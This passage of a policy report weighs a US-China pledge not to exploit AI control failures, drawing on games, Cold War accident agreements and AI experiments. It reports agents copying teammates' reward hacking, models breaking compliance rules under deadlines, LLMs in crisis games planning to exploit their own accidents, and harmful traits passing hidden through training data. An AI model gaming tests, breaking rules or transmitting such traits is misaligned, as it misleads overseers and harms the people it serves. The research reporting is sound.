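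Punishments had a stronger effect when they cost something to administer and when the same people kept playing together. Both conditions could hold between the United States and China, since cutting trade as a punishment would hurt both countries and they will have to deal with each other after any emergency. It made no measurable difference whether a central authority or the players themselves controlled the incentives, which is mildly encouraging because the two states have no authority above them.

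A newer meta-analysis, *Institutions and cooperation*, covers six decades of experiments and reaches a similar conclusion. Of the features it examined, sanctions and communication raised cooperation most. It also found that people cooperate more when their interests conflict less, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the laboratory results to overtaking, where one state's gain is very nearly the other's loss. The results are more relevant to attacks on a state that is fighting a runaway system, because both sides want the system contained.

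### Promises and emergencies in crisis games

Role-playing games come closer than controlled experiments to the decisions governments would face, but they give much weaker evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which teams play the United States, China and large technology companies as they develop increasingly powerful AI. Unlike the players in the race experiment, these teams could negotiate, sign treaties and act in secret.

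Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games, and they often broke these agreements. After a treaty was signed, the facilitator could ask each team privately whether it would comply or try to cheat. Cheating was harder if the teams had put effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. For example, a team playing Microsoft signed a treaty against advancing AI capabilities before the safety research was complete, then continued the work in secret.

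Teams also stole AI models and research secrets in many games. In quite a few, the trailing side attacked the leading side to stop it from finishing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a prior agreement guaranteeing each side's autonomy was critical to avoiding such attacks, because without one the trailing side could see the leading side's success as a threat to its existence. A restraint pledge is meant to reduce the same fear.

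The games may exaggerate cheating because they had formal conditions for winning and a known final stage. A team that broke its word near the end had no future relationship to protect. The three facilitators also designed the game, decided the results of many actions and wrote the study. But most groups included people with some AI expertise, and many players already cared about AI's dangers. Even so, no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

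Those games were mainly about races, but a control failure occurred by accident in a 2018 crisis exercise called Red Horizon. According to the Davis Center's *Race Against the AI*, a software crash let an AI program take over the American team's simulated nuclear forces and prepare a first strike on Russia and China. The team wondered whether the other sides could see the missiles and how to signal that it was a mistake. A specialist cancelled the launches by hand with about five seconds to spare. The American team then kept the incident secret until the final debriefing, so its rivals could neither help nor take advantage.

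The research organisation RAND has studied more directly how officials might handle such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which current and former US officials and policy analysts played members of the National Security Council. The exercises began with a huge cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world.

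The players worried that China and other states would exploit the crisis, and asked for ways to deter them while the United States was busy with the AI agents. Yet all four groups thought that containing the agents would require cooperation with China. They wanted a private channel to Beijing, set up in advance. Smith and colleagues write that the players thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China around Taiwan while working closely with it to lock down networks. The players would treat the attack as an act of war if they blamed China for it, so the choice between confrontation and cooperation depended on knowing quickly who was responsible.

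A restraint pledge might have eased this conflict by giving the players a reason to put fewer forces on alert, but the exercises did not test that. No team played China, so the exercises show what American officials might fear from a rival but not how the rival would behave.

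## Whether AI systems copy each other's unsafe behaviour

Two governments could keep a restraint pledge and still see safety decline if AI systems or their developers picked up unsafe habits from one another. The argument that this will happen is that one AI system gains by dropping a safeguard, a rival system or its developer sees the gain, and the rival drops the safeguard too. Suppose two companies sell AI agents that write software, and both require a person's approval before the agents change anything important. If one company drops this requirement, its agents finish sooner and it wins customers from the other.

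The other company's agents could then see what their competitors do and imitate it. Its next model could learn the same behaviour from training on text that the competitor's agents wrote. Or its managers could deliberately remove the wait. A government would need different measures against each. Most of the experiments concern imitation among agents that work together.

### Agents that see a teammate cheat

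The largest set of experiments is about reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task as intended. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Their instructions were not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

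In most of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work, which usually showed whether the system had accepted it. The table shows the share of agents that cheated after seeing each kind of record. The rows come from several experiments, so comparisons between them are approximate.

| What the record contained | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
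| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked and almost always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves. Catching a cheat therefore did not reliably stop other agents that saw it from cheating.

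These figures are for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. A single accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, followed the rule in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test each time.

Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat without a warning, compared with 12 of 80 after one warning and 2 of 80 after two. But when the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

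Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The habit lasted longer within a single conversation. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. The models' weights never changed, so the imitation mostly fades when the conversation ends, unless a developer later trains a model on the results.

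### Advantage or permission

The argument about rivals holds only if agents copy unsafe behaviour because it benefits them. Han's race models assume this kind of imitation, with developers more likely to copy a competitor the more it earns. Vaid's agents don't fit that assumption well, because an agent that copied only what benefited it would have little reason to copy a cheat that had led to a rejection or a penalty.

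Vaid suggests that the agents read acceptance as permission. In one test, 30 of 68 agents working alone, with no cheat to copy, cheated after reading a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. Agents that copied an accepted cheat also often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, though such reasoning can leave out the real cause of a model's behaviour.

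A cheat in the record also showed agents a method that worked on problems where every honest solution failed. This may be why many copied even a rejected cheat. Agents could still have copied partly to gain an advantage, because an accepted submission is both approved and successful, and the experiments do not fully separate the effects of approval and success.

The agents were teammates, however, and one agent's success did not harm the others. Between agents of competing companies, copying should be less likely in one respect, because a rival's conduct is weak evidence of what an agent's own operators permit. But the damage from losing to a rival should push agents toward copying. The 94% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often rivals would copy each other.

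### A different ranking of models

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) also found large differences between models, but the models ranked in a different order. They trained small models to cheat on programming tests, then gave other models examples of the resulting code as references for new problems. Unlike Vaid's problems, these had correct solutions that could pass the tests. The table shows how often four models cheated after receiving ten examples from one of the small models.

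| Model | Cheated on the first attempt | Cheated after failing once and seeing the test results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | Under 1% | 25% |

The right-hand column covers only cases where the first attempt failed. That may explain the low figure for Claude Opus 4.7, because many of its first attempts had already passed by cheating. When the examples came from a different small model and showed a different kind of cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 copied it on the first attempt less than 20% of the time.

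In Vaid's experiments, the OpenAI models copied readily and the Claude model never did, but in Hu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 almost never copied at first, while Claude Opus 4.7 usually did. The two studies used different model versions and different tasks, so neither ranking shows that one company's models are generally safer. Hu and colleagues also caution that a model may fail to copy a cheat because it can't reproduce it. That explanation is less likely for GPT-5.5, which is very capable and began to cheat once it saw the results of a failed test.

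They also studied chains, in which each agent learned from the code of the one before and only the first agent saw the original cheat. A small amount of cheating grows along a chain if its growth factor is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1:

growth factor = *k* × θ / *h*

Suppose each agent sees *k* = 5 examples. If exactly one is a cheat, the agent has a θ = 6% chance of cheating successfully. If none is, its chance of passing is *h*. On easy problems, where *h* is 60%, the share of cheats is multiplied by 0.5 at each step, so a 2% share falls to about 0.5% after two steps. On hard problems, where *h* is 20%, the factor is 1.5 and the share rises to about 4.5%. Honest successes dilute the cheats, so cheating spreads most easily where honest success is rare. In one chain of Gemini agents working on hard problems, cheating became more common and the code comments justifying it became more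 persuasive.

Another experiment is relevant to the first step of the argument, that an AI system gains by dropping a safeguard. Hu and colleagues asked AI models to assign each task to one of four agents, using the agents' past results. Several models chose a cheating agent more often than the honest version of the same agent, even though the models themselves did not cheat. Unsafe behaviour could therefore spread without imitation if customers who judge agents by their test results give more work to the ones that cheat.

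### Agents that face rivals or outside firms

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) describes the experiment closest to one company learning from another's experience. Twelve models acted as purchasing agents for a company under an environmental rule that favoured certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as other suppliers. Some agents learned that another company had been fined for breaking the rule. When penalties were small and audits unlikely, this news raised compliance from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash.

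News that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance significantly in only two of the twelve models, by 41 percentage points in Nemotron 3 Super and 28 in Grok. News of a peer's punishment therefore had a larger effect than news of its escape, though some models already complied so rarely that they had little room to get worse. Okamoto and colleagues also found that a request with an urgent deadline reduced compliance to 9% or less in every model when the rule was mildly worded and weakly enforced and the agent had no separate instruction to obey the law. Agents working for companies in a race would presumably receive many such requests.

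Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the AI race game that Fernández Domingos and Han had given to people. Over the first five rounds, the models' rates of unsafe play varied widely:

| Player | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
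| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The opponent's last move was the best predictor of unsafe play for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, but not for most of the models. The best predictor was the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models. For some models, the estimated effect of an opponent's unsafe move was weak or the opposite of its effect on people. The race game therefore provides little evidence that AI models generally match an unsafe rival.

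The models played against copies of themselves, so the experiment could not show whether a cautious model becomes reckless when it faces a reckless model from another company. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this most thoroughly in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not in the table. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. A model that cannot work out what a strategy earns may still copy it, but not because it has calculated that copying is to its advantage.

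Instructions also changed how models responded to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano normally played unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, this pattern reversed, and the model played unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. A developer's instructions can therefore matter more than a rival's progress.

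Crisis games bear less directly on copying, but they show how models treat a rival's restraint. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Eight of the available moves involved a concession, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually promised restraint and kept its word. Its opponents learned that they could safely escalate, and it lost all four such games against other models. When a deadline threatened it with defeat, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight games.

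Payne also built accidents into the game. The simulation occasionally replaced a leader's chosen move with a more aggressive one, and only that leader knew it was an accident, so it looked like a deliberate attack to the opponent. Some models then planned to exploit how frightening their own accident had made them look. A state might likewise mistake an attack on its networks by a rival's runaway AI system for a deliberate one, which is a reason to have people confirm an incident over a hotline before any automated response.

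These results come from only a few games per pairing, played by models that newer ones have since replaced. The setup also gave the models personalities and a contest to win. Still, earlier wargames found similar tendencies. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts a study in which every model was prone to arms-racing and none de-escalated over the course of a simulated crisis. If governments relied on such models during a control failure, the advice they received might tend to treat another state's promise of restraint as weakness.

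### Traits that pass through training

Imitation during a task usually ends with the task, but training can make a trait last. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, and the student may learn any unsafe behaviour those outputs contain. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that traits can also pass through data that seems unrelated to them, an effect called subliminal learning.

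In their simplest experiment, researchers told a teacher model to prefer owls, had it produce sequences of numbers, and trained a student model on those numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training.

Harmful traits passed between models in the same way. Cloud and colleagues gave a version of GPT-4.1 broadly harmful tendencies by training it on insecure computer code. They then had it write number sequences and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the remaining data gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the comparison models. With training data made up of correct, harmless-looking solutions to school mathematics problems, the rate was about 8%, against less than 1% for the comparison models. Some answers endorsed violence, which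 appeared nowhere in the training data.

The effect has an important condition. It appeared only when teacher and student had the same base model, or base models that behaved almost identically. Showing a model the numbers without training it on them had no effect, so this differs from the copying that Vaid observed. A mathematical result helps to explain the condition. Let *x* be the change that training made to the teacher's internal parameters, and *y* the change that one small step of imitation makes to the student's. If both started from the same parameters, Cloud and colleagues prove that

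*x* · *y* ≥ 0

which means that the step cannot move the student away from what the teacher learned and will almost always move it closer, whatever the data is about.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later found weaker transfer between different models. They trained many pairs of small models and counted the runs in which the student preferred the teacher's favourite animal more strongly than every comparison student did. The last column gives the typical percentage-point increase in those runs.

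| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but it makes a large difference. Tang and colleagues tested harmless preferences in models far smaller than today's leading ones, so the table does not show how easily unsafe behaviour would pass between American and Chinese models. They also cite two 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text that researchers had filtered.

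Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a popular shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, but Tang and colleagues also found it when they trained whole models. Whatever the cause, a company may not be able to prevent the effect just by filtering visibly bad examples out of its training data.

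### The distillation accusations of September 2026

Distillation between rival countries is already a diplomatic issue. In a September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of drawing billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024, and of using resellers to get around access restrictions. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of this. They accept distillation as a legitimate technique but object to the scale of these campaigns and to the breach of American companies' terms of use.

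The advisory calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's separate figures measure distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole. Some of the advisory's dates are also doubtful, since it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September.

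The agencies complain about the transfer of capabilities such as reasoning and programming, and do not claim that unsafe traits were transferred too. Because the Chinese companies have their own base models, the research on subliminal learning suggests that hidden traits would pass only weakly. Visible habits could pass more easily. For example, if an American model's answers included reward hacking, a model trained on those answers could learn it even with a different base model.

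The agencies advise American companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the data is worth less. This is meant to protect commercial secrets, but it could create a safety problem, because the altered answers may end up in the training data of a model that millions of people use. A Chinese developer that found strange faults in its model would also have trouble telling whether they came from this kind of protection or from deliberate sabotage.

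Stealing a model's weights during a control failure would carry a greater risk of passing on hidden traits. Suppose State B loses control of a model, and State A steals its weights and trains a copy on text that the runaway system wrote. The copy and the original share a base model, and hidden traits pass most strongly between models that do. State B faces a similar danger if it rebuilds by training a related model on the failed model's output. Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety checks cover where models and training data came from, as well as how the models behave.

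### Developers who loosen limits on purpose

A developer can copy a rival's lower safety standards even if no AI system copies another's behaviour. For example, its managers might see a competitor release a model after a shorter safety test and shorten their own. The most direct evidence on this is how companies have treated their safety pledges under competition. The experiments with AI agents provide little evidence about it, because the agents did not set the rules they worked under.

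A faster release or a higher test score becomes public within days, while an accident may come much later or stay secret. A looser safety limit therefore looks better to competitors than it is, which adds to the pressure to copy it. Hidden accidents have the same effect on the imitating developers in Han's race models.

As companies delegate more work to AI, it may become harder to tell a developer's decision from an agent's imitation. An agent that helps plan a safety test might learn that a rival finished its test in half the time, and recommend matching that time. A manager who approved the plan without asking where it came from would be copying the rival without having decided to.

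### What a pledge between governments could change

A restraint pledge would do little directly to stop agents from copying each other's cheating, since a cheat can spread through a team of agents before any official hears of it. Developers are better placed to act. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes tests hidden from the agents, and warning the team before the system accepts a cheat. Governments could pass such warnings between countries if a pledge made them more willing to report failures.

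A detailed public report of a failure might teach other agents to repeat it, since a third of Vaid's agents cheated after seeing a cheat that a reviewer had almost always rejected. But news of a fine made Okamoto's agents more careful. Governments could therefore publish what a failure cost and who paid for it, and share the technical details only with the engineers who need them.

A pledge could do more about traits that pass through training. It would already forbid State A to steal a runaway model and require it to delete any copy that spread to its servers. The drafters could extend both rules to the model's outputs, and forbid either state to plant harmful traits in data that the other is likely to use. State A would have a selfish reason to comply, because it might otherwise build the fault that caused the emergency into its own systems. But inspectors would struggle to prove that a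 model had learned from forbidden text, and a pledge limited to emergencies would not cover everyday distillation.

Deliberate loosening of safeguards is the hardest to prevent with a pledge about emergencies. A pledge could remove one motive for it, the fear that a rival will exploit any shutdown, and more honest reporting would let developers see the drawbacks of looser limits as well as the benefits. But the pledge would not stop a company from shortening its safety tests because a competitor had done so. To prevent that, the two governments would have to agree on minimum tests that apply at all times and check that companies carry them out.

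## How rival states have treated each other's accidents and emergencies

The United States and the Soviet Union worried about each other's accidents for most of the Cold War and signed several agreements to deal with them. Most of these agreements oblige the state in trouble to report or explain what has happened. Only a few clauses restrain the other state, and no agreement contains a full restraint pledge. Even so, this record is some of the best real-world evidence on whether states would keep such a pledge.

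### The 1971 Accidents Agreement

The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) gives the text of the Accidents Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed during talks on limiting strategic weapons. Article 2 requires each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The weapon's owner must also make every effort to disarm or destroy it before it causes damage.

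Other articles require each country to notify the other when its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, if this could lead to war. Each country must also give notice before launching missiles that will leave its own territory in the other's direction. Urgent messages go over the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

Article 5 comes closest to restraining the bystander. It requires each side, in other unexplained nuclear incidents, to act in a way that makes the other less likely to misread its actions. If there had been an unexplained explosion at a Soviet missile base, for example, an American president who put bombers on alert might have breached Article 5, because Moscow could have taken the alert for the start of an attack. But the United States could have spied on the damaged base, or demanded concessions in return for staying calm, without breaking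 the agreement.

Neither side had much reason to cheat. A government whose weapon has gone off by accident badly wants its rival to know that it was not an attack. The agreement does allow secrecy in cases where a government might benefit from it, because the weapon's owner decides whether an accident could lead to war, and there are no inspections.

The agreement also did not stop one side from exploiting the other's losses. In 1968, the Soviet missile submarine K-129 sank in the Pacific, and the Americans found it after the Soviet navy could not. In 1974, three years after the agreement, the CIA secretly raised part of the wreck with a ship that posed as a deep-sea mining vessel.

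The United States and Russia still send each other routine notifications of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement, according to Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026). In *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) describe the offices that carry such messages, where staff contact their counterparts every two hours to test the line. They admit that the centres' effect on the risk of war is hard to measure, but believe the centres have proved their worth. It is impressive that the messages have continued through the war in Ukraine, but a state gives up almost nothing by sending one, and would risk looking like an attacker if it launched without notice.

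### Incidents at sea

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement required more, because each navy had to stop doing something it found useful. During the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft regularly harassed each other to drive off spy ships, disrupt exercises or show resolve. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber made several close passes of an American aircraft carrier and then crashed into the sea, killing its crew (Pedrozo, 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*).

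The rules listed by the Federation of American Scientists require ships to keep a safe distance, even while spying, and forbid them from simulating attacks on each other. Aircraft may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each navy reports incidents to the other through its naval attaché, and the two meet every year to review them. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships.

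*Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, a 2012 study by the Institute for National Strategic Studies, gives three main reasons why both sides wanted these rules: they feared that a collision could grow into a war, relations were improving, and each now ran similar spying missions that the other could harass. A Soviet interpreter also told the Americans privately that Soviet admirals did not fully trust their young captains. The United States kept an area it valued outside the rules by insisting, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, that they exclude encounters between submarines.

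Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement. Other figures show a much smaller drop. Bogart (2018), in *Book Review*, cites David Winkler's history, which lists about 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972 and over 300 reportable incidents from 1972 to 2016. That is roughly nine a year before the agreement and seven a year after it. But the later count includes incidents with China, and an agreement that sets up a reporting procedure will probably produce more reports.

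The size of the decline also depends on the starting year. The Institute for National Strategic Studies notes that incidents at sea had already dropped sharply in late 1968 and 1969, then risen again in 1970, so some of the later fall might have happened without an agreement. The agreement probably did reduce dangerous encounters, since officials who dealt with them at the time thought so, but these numbers are not enough to determine by how much.

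The two navies' handling of complaints is better evidence. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of eight violations around one American ship in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). A Pentagon lawyer objected that the Soviets could call this a breach, and that the review was the proper place to complain. The Americans went to Moscow for the review, though they declined the usual lavish outings.

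In September 1983, after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, Soviet ships interfered with American and Japanese efforts to recover the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement, according to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016). The commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled telling the Soviets to "cut it out" and said that they did. An American delegate quoted by Winkler said the Soviet navy valued the agreement because it gave it a direct relationship with the US Navy that no other Soviet service had. The Soviet navy risked losing that relationship if it ignored the protest.

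This gives some hope that a restraint pledge could prevent open exploitation of an emergency, but not hidden exploitation. The Soviet Union secretly recovered the airliner's flight recorders that autumn and hid them until 1992.

The agreement has not ended dangerous behaviour either. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea, in waters that Moscow claimed as its own and so considered outside the agreement. In April 2016, as Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016) reports, Russian jets flew within an estimated 30 feet of an American destroyer, and two months later both countries reaffirmed the agreement. In *Beyond Competition*, the historian Yuan Zhang argues that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing the tension behind it.

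### Chernobyl and the conventions of 1986

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. A Soviet safety official later said that Moscow heard of the trouble in less than three hours. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Admit Experiments at Chernobyl* reports that the Kremlin acknowledged the accident nearly three days after it happened, once Scandinavian detectors had picked up the radiation and Sweden had demanded an explanation.

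Notes of the Politburo's meeting on 28 April, in the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986), record that Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to issue a statement quickly. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the explosion and the radioactive cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko wanted wording that would not cause panic. Soviet television announced that day that a reactor was damaged and that help was on its way to the injured. The announcement, quoted in RFE/RL's *Breaking The News*, gave no radiation levels and no warning to neighbouring countries.

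Nobody in these notes worries that the United States might attack or steal something during the emergency, so a promise not to do so would probably not have made the Soviet Union speak sooner. Gorbachev later complained about propaganda, accusing the West on 14 May of an "unbridled anti-Soviet campaign" (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Says the ‘Worst Is Over,’ Blasts West ‘Lies’*). In a statement of the same date (Reagan Library, 1986), the US government denied making political capital out of the disaster, repeated its offer of help and blamed any false reports on Soviet secrecy.

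Gorbachev then wrote to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In the *Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev* (1986), he proposed a system for notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and a way for states in trouble to ask for help. He also wanted to prevent attempts at "using nuclear accidents to heighten tension and mistrust". The Soviet Union, which had just had the accident, was asking for a kind of non-exploitation rule. The two conventions that governments adopted that September took up his ideas on notification and help, but did not include such a rule.

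The 1986 *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* obliges a state to "forthwith notify" others of an accident, directly or through the IAEA (text from the Centre for International Law). It covers reactors, fuel plants, waste sites and the transport of nuclear material. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency, the duty applies to radioactive releases that could cross a border and matter for safety in another state. States may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. The convention took effect a month after its adoption and now has 136 parties.

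Under the companion convention on assistance, a state can ask others for help, and they must promptly say whether they can give it. The state in trouble keeps overall control of the work on its territory. Article 6 requires both sides to protect confidential information they learn through the assistance and to use it only for that assistance. This is a promise not to exploit an emergency, although the only outside states it binds are those that come to help. An AI pledge could use almost the same wording, since a state that has lost control of an AI system would also worry about what foreign engineers might learn and how they might use it.

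A state can still try to hide an accident. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to a probable source in the southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there. The amounts reaching other countries were too small to be dangerous, so it is debatable whether the Early Notification Convention would have required a report. Other countries can at least detect radiation. A runaway AI system may leave nothing comparable to detect, so its operators would have more reason to hope they could keep it secret.

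### Protecting the emergency crew

In 2015, a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on voluntary norms for states in cyberspace. The General Assembly called on all states to be guided by them. Under one norm, states should not harm the information systems of another state's authorised emergency response teams, which contain and repair the damage from cyberattacks, and should not use their own teams to carry out attacks. Under another, states should answer appropriate requests for help when an attack hits another state's critical infrastructure, including requests to stop an attack coming from their own territory.

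The first of these norms comes closer than any other text here to banning attacks on a state during a control failure, because the same teams would probably help contain a runaway system. It is also easy to follow, since two states that disagree about almost everything can still list the networks that each will leave alone.

Another norm in the same set, against damaging critical infrastructure, failed quickly. In December 2015, the month the General Assembly endorsed the set, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They also flooded a power company's telephone lines with fake calls, so customers struggled to report the outage. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The power company was not a national response team, but the fake calls were meant to obstruct people dealing with an emergency.

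Clear public examples of a state disabling another's national response team are hard to find. States may be respecting the norm, they may see little use in such attacks, or victims may be keeping quiet. But Russian intelligence has spied on the US Department of Homeland Security, the parent of the American response team, in an operation that spread through SolarWinds software and came to light in 2020. The norm forbids harming a team's systems, and Russia could argue that copying emails does not harm the computers that store them.

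The norm on requests for help appears to have worked at least once. In January 2022, Russia's security service arrested members of REvil, a gang that had extorted money from American companies, and said that it had acted at the request of the United States. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation soon ended. Russia gave up little by making the arrests, and it was negotiating with the United States over Ukraine at the time, so it may have hoped to get something in return.

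### Helping a rival to keep control

States have occasionally gone beyond restraint and helped a rival avoid losing control. The American nuclear locks that Rendall and colleagues mention, called permissive action links, prevent a crew from arming a weapon without a code from higher command. In December 1962, soon after the United States began installing them, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt similar locks.

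The speech described the idea of the locks and the reasons for having them, but left out working designs, which could have helped someone defeat the locks and revealed how American weapons worked. The Soviet Union built its own controls, but it had long worried about disloyal officers and might have built them anyway.

An AI developer could make the same distinction by telling a rival that a containment method works, and why, while withholding any code that reveals how the underlying model operates.

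The United States gave much more practical help after 1991, when the Soviet Union collapsed and thousands of nuclear weapons were left in newly independent states. Under a programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, it paid to store and transport weapons securely and to destroy missiles. This may be the best example of a state helping a former rival that had lost control. But the United States was also paying to get rid of missiles that had been aimed at it, and Russia was too weak to be much of a competitor. Neither would be true of an AI failure during a close race.

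### The United States and China

China and the United States, the two countries most likely to need an AI restraint pledge, have a worse record than the Cold War rivals did. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 spy plane about 70 miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing on the island. Pedrozo writes that China held the crew for eleven days. It released them after Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorised landing. Chinese specialists had access to the plane's secret equipment, which the crew had not managed to destroy completely, and China returned the aircraft in pieces that July.

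This is the clearest case here of a state exploiting a rival's emergency, and it involved both theft and the extraction of concessions. China saw it differently, because a plane sent to spy on it had been involved in the death of a Chinese pilot. China had also made no promise to act otherwise. The 1989 US-Soviet *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* set procedures for military personnel who entered the other country's territory by mistake or in an emergency, and restricted harmful interference with each other's command networks. The United States and China had only a 1998 agreement on maritime consultations, which the Institute for National Strategic Studies describes as vaguer than the US-Soviet agreement and lacking its detailed rules.

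Hotlines between the United States and China have not helped much. The two presidents have had a direct line since 1998 and the defence ministries since 2008. During the 2001 crisis, the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, had trouble getting Chinese officials to take his calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart. Kurt Campbell, the White House coordinator for Asia policy, said in 2021 that when Americans had tried to use the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

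China has also repeatedly broken off agreed military contacts, usually in response to an American action over Taiwan, according to an article by the U.S. Naval Institute. In November 2023, President Xi agreed to reopen them. By contrast, the American and Soviet navies held their reviews throughout the Cold War, with one notable six-month delay in 1985, after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer. The reviews were also private, which allowed a Soviet admiral to admit that one of his pilots had broken the rules. According to the article, a Chinese admiral would be unlikely to do so today, when each side publishes videos of the other's misconduct.

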